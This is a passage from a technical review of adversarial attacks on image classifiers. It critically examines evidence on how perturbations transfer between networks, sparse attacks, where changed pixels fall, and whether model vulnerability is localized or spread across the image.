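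Wang and colleagues calculate the average interaction by comparing what each pixel's change adds to the complete perturbation with what it achieves alone. The first quantity is also what an attacker loses by deleting that change. If interactions are small, the effect of deleting several changes should be close to the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately. Truncation should therefore be more predictable for perturbations designed to transfer, although it won't necessarily do less damage, since independent contributions can still be very unequal.

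In a 2022 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve existing methods for improving transfer all reduce interactions. They attribute the link between interactions and transfer to the runner-up class. If the source model ranks "dog" second for an image of a cat, the attack pushes the image towards "dog", which is less effective against a model that ranks "horse" second. When the source model has no clear runner-up, the attack mainly lowers the score for "cat", which should work on both models. By their analysis, such perturbations also have smaller interactions.

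The evidence for this account is weaker than the twelve methods suggest. The correlation test used 50 images, and the proofs leave out the clipping and sign operations that most of these attacks use. They also measure interactions in the loss, which can be curved even if the margin is linear.

*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) applies the idea to vision-language models. It proves that its perturbations have smaller interactions than those of an earlier attack and concludes that they must transfer better. But a correlation observed across image classifiers cannot guarantee better transfer, so only success rates on other models can show whether it occurs.

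Sparse perturbations transfer poorly. Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool perturbations from each of three networks on the other two. The last column gives the results of their random control for each network:

| Network under attack | Perturbations from the other two networks | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 25.3% and 28.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 10.8% and 17.5% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8.2% and 12.1% | 14.5% |

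In three of the six cases, the transferred perturbation did worse than random changes. The numbers of changed coordinates do not match exactly, so the comparison is rough, but most of what SparseFool found was clearly specific to one network.

### Whether the changed pixels lie on the object

Perturbations that fail to transfer can still lie in similar parts of the image. In the images Modas and colleagues examined, the changes for all three networks lay around important areas such as an animal's head, but the arrangement of changed pixels differed between networks. On CIFAR-10, the changed pixels sometimes looked like features of the wrong class. When the model classified a bird as a plane, they seemed to trace wings or a tail, and when it predicted a deer, they resembled antlers.

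*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) replaced this kind of inspection with a score. Its attack optimises a mask and the changes inside it together, while limiting both the number of changed coordinates and the size of each change. The score compares the changed pixels with the boxes that human annotators drew around objects in ImageNet. It is the number of changed pixels inside the box, divided by the size of the box plus the number of changed pixels outside it. SAIF scored 0.126 for untargeted attacks and 0.118 for targeted ones, against 0.006 for SparseFool and 0.001 for GreedyFool.

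These scores depend heavily on how many pixels an attack changes. In a 299 by 299 pixel image, a box covering half of it contains about 44,700 pixels. An attack that changed 27 pixels, GreedyFool's median on ImageNet, would score only 0.0006 even if all of them fell on the object. GreedyFool's score of 0.001 is therefore compatible with every changed pixel falling on the object.

SAIF's own score is hard to explain. Imtiaz and colleagues give the limit on changes as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. Even with 2,000 changed pixels, all inside the box, a score of 0.126 would require a box covering at most about 18% of the image. Comparing the share of changes that fall inside the box with the share of the image that the box covers would be more informative. If 80% of an attack's changes fall in a box covering 40% of the image, the box contains twice as many changes as it would if they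 were spread evenly, however many pixels the attack changes.

The pictures from SAIF also show that the target class affects which parts of the image an attack changes. SAIF mostly changed an animal's face to make the model mistake it for another animal, and mostly changed its body to make the model mistake it for an object. Which pixels are vulnerable therefore depends on the image, the model and the target class.

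The location of the changes also depends on the attack's constraints. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) compared its changes with class activation maps, which highlight the areas that support the model's answer. When the attack had to change pixels in groups, the groups covered the most important parts of the object, but when it could choose single pixels, some lay off the object because they were more effective there. If an attack is designed to stay hidden, the location also depends partly on human vision. *IAP* (2025), for instance, places its patch where the model is vulnerable and a viewer is unlikely to notice large changes.

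"Foreground" also has more than one meaning. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines it by what catches a viewer's eye, which can be a few scattered fixation points or one connected object. An annotator's bounding box includes background in its corners, and a class activation map may leave out half the object. The same perturbation could therefore lie mostly in the foreground under one definition and mostly outside it under another.

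For segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports that pixels near object boundaries or in complex textures are the easiest to affect, and that attacks optimised on the foreground work better than those that use the whole image.

### Choosing changes by place

An experimenter can also fix the place in advance. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined three attacks on Inception v3 to a central region of the image and recomputed the changes inside it:

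| Share of pixels open to change | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 25% | 22% | 36% | 72% |

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack counted as successful if they produced a wrong answer within 250 steps. FGSM only had to halve the model's confidence in its original answer, so the first column is not comparable with the others.

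The Carlini-Wagner attack probably lost the least because it has no fixed limit on each change and can make larger changes when confined to a smaller region. PGD should not be able to do this, but Reddy and Gujral report that the range of its changes nearly quadrupled in the smallest region. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, the range should at most double, so PGD's changes may have exceeded the stated limit.

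The test is weak evidence. It used 50 images from nine classes, so the true rate behind PGD's 36% could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. It also did not compare the centre with a region of equal size at the edge of the image or with a scattered set of pixels. The results therefore show how much confining an attack to a quarter of the image weakens it, but not whether the centre is a good quarter to choose.

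*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) isolates the effect of location much better. It pastes ten ready-made adversarial patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet images. Each patch's content stays the same, so differences in the model's response to it across positions must come from the location. The resulting maps for a ResNet-50 contain stable hot spots. However, a patch pasted over a dog's face also hides the face. Pasting plain grey squares in the same positions would show how much of each hot spot is due to covering the object.

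### Spread over pixels but compact in another basis

Whether a perturbation is sparse depends on what one counts. The unit can be a coordinate, a pixel, a block of pixels, or a pattern that covers the whole image. If eight neighbouring pixels change by +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε and so on, all eight entries are non-zero, but a single frequency describes the pattern. Conversely, a change to one pixel contains equal amounts of every frequency. Removing the changes to four of the eight pixels would halve the strength of the pattern and add new frequencies, even though the pattern was already as sparse as possible in terms of frequency.

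*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies this principle by covering satellite images with artificial fog made from smooth noise. The fog changes nearly every pixel, but most of the perturbation lies in the low frequencies. After JPEG compression or smoothing, the fog remained more effective than PGD, whose pixel-by-pixel changes contain more of the fine detail that compression and smoothing remove.

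*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) states that pixel-space attacks typically exploit high-frequency features. But high frequency alone can't explain an attack's effect, because the finest diagonal detail of a PGD perturbation did almost no damage by itself in a wavelet experiment by Niu and colleagues. Attacks also aren't always concentrated in a few components of a standard basis. Ilyas and colleagues looked for sparsity in the wavelet components of gradients and did not find it.

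Adversarial changes are more often compact inside the network. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, recorded how attacks changed the activations in a deep layer of each of five convolutional networks. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these changes varied most. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the directions accounted for half of the variance, and between 7.6% and 58.3% accounted for 90%.

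Perturbations that covered the whole image needed more components than patches did. In a ResNet-50 layer with 2,048 channels, capturing half of the variance took about 55 components for PGD and about six for a patch. Some concentration is inevitable because the method selects the directions that capture the most variance. Running the same analysis on random noise of equal size would show how much of the concentration is specific to attacks.

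Mikriukov and colleagues also tested how individual directions affect the classification, which variance alone does not show. They used a related method to split the internal changes into three components, then moved the activations along one component at a time. One or two of the three usually weakened the original class and strengthened the target, though more slowly than the full change did, while another often strengthened the original class. Because they moved the activations directly, there may be no small image change that would produce exactly these shifts.

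Attacks with the same target often shared internal directions, even when they started from different classes or used different methods. The patch attack's directions were the most distinct, but in one ResNet-18 test, one of them closely matched a direction from each of the three dense attacks. Perturbations that change very different sets of pixels can therefore push a network in much the same direction.

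### Sufficient pixels and necessary pixels

A successful sparse attack proves that changing certain pixels to specific values is enough to cause an error. Concluding that the weakness lies in those pixels requires also showing that the attack is harder when they can't be changed.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) illustrates how a set of locations can be sufficient for an attack without any one of them being necessary. Many classifiers compute features for each cell of a coarse grid and average them before classifying the image. In the paper's example, a targeted PGD attack succeeded by flipping enough local predictions to outweigh the correct ones. Suppose the grid has 49 cells, each intact cell adds 2 points to the right class's lead, and each flipped cell subtracts 6. Flipping any 13 cells is then enough, and there are more than 260 billion ways to choose them. An attack that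 finds one of these sets has found a sufficient support, but any cell in it could be replaced by one outside it.

This mechanism is the strongest argument that the weakness is spread across the image. It would explain why randomly deleting pixel changes weakens a strong perturbation so little, and why an X drawn without regard to the image's content can fool CLIP. It is also consistent with the poor transfer of SparseFool's perturbations between networks, since many sets of pixels could work and the attack could find a different one for each network.

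The best evidence that location matters comes from experiments that vary the location and control for other factors. Preventing an attack from changing some regions makes it harder than preventing it from changing others, and these regions are largely the same for two quite different attacks. Identical patches do more damage in some positions than in others. SEAL's protection nearly disappeared when it used random pixels under the same limits.

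The two accounts conflict much less if they apply at different scales. The object, or part of it, may be much more sensitive than the background, while individual pixels within it are largely interchangeable. This would fit the results for SparseFool, which changes the same part of an animal on every network but different pixels within that part. The limits on the attack also matter, because larger changes can make up for a poor location.

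A direct pixel-level test would be to find a successful support, forbid those pixels, and rerun the attack with the same limits, repeating until it fails. The number of successful rounds would be the number of separate supports in the image. In the 1,000-pixel example, the image with 25 useful pixels would allow one round, and the image with 500 would allow up to 25.
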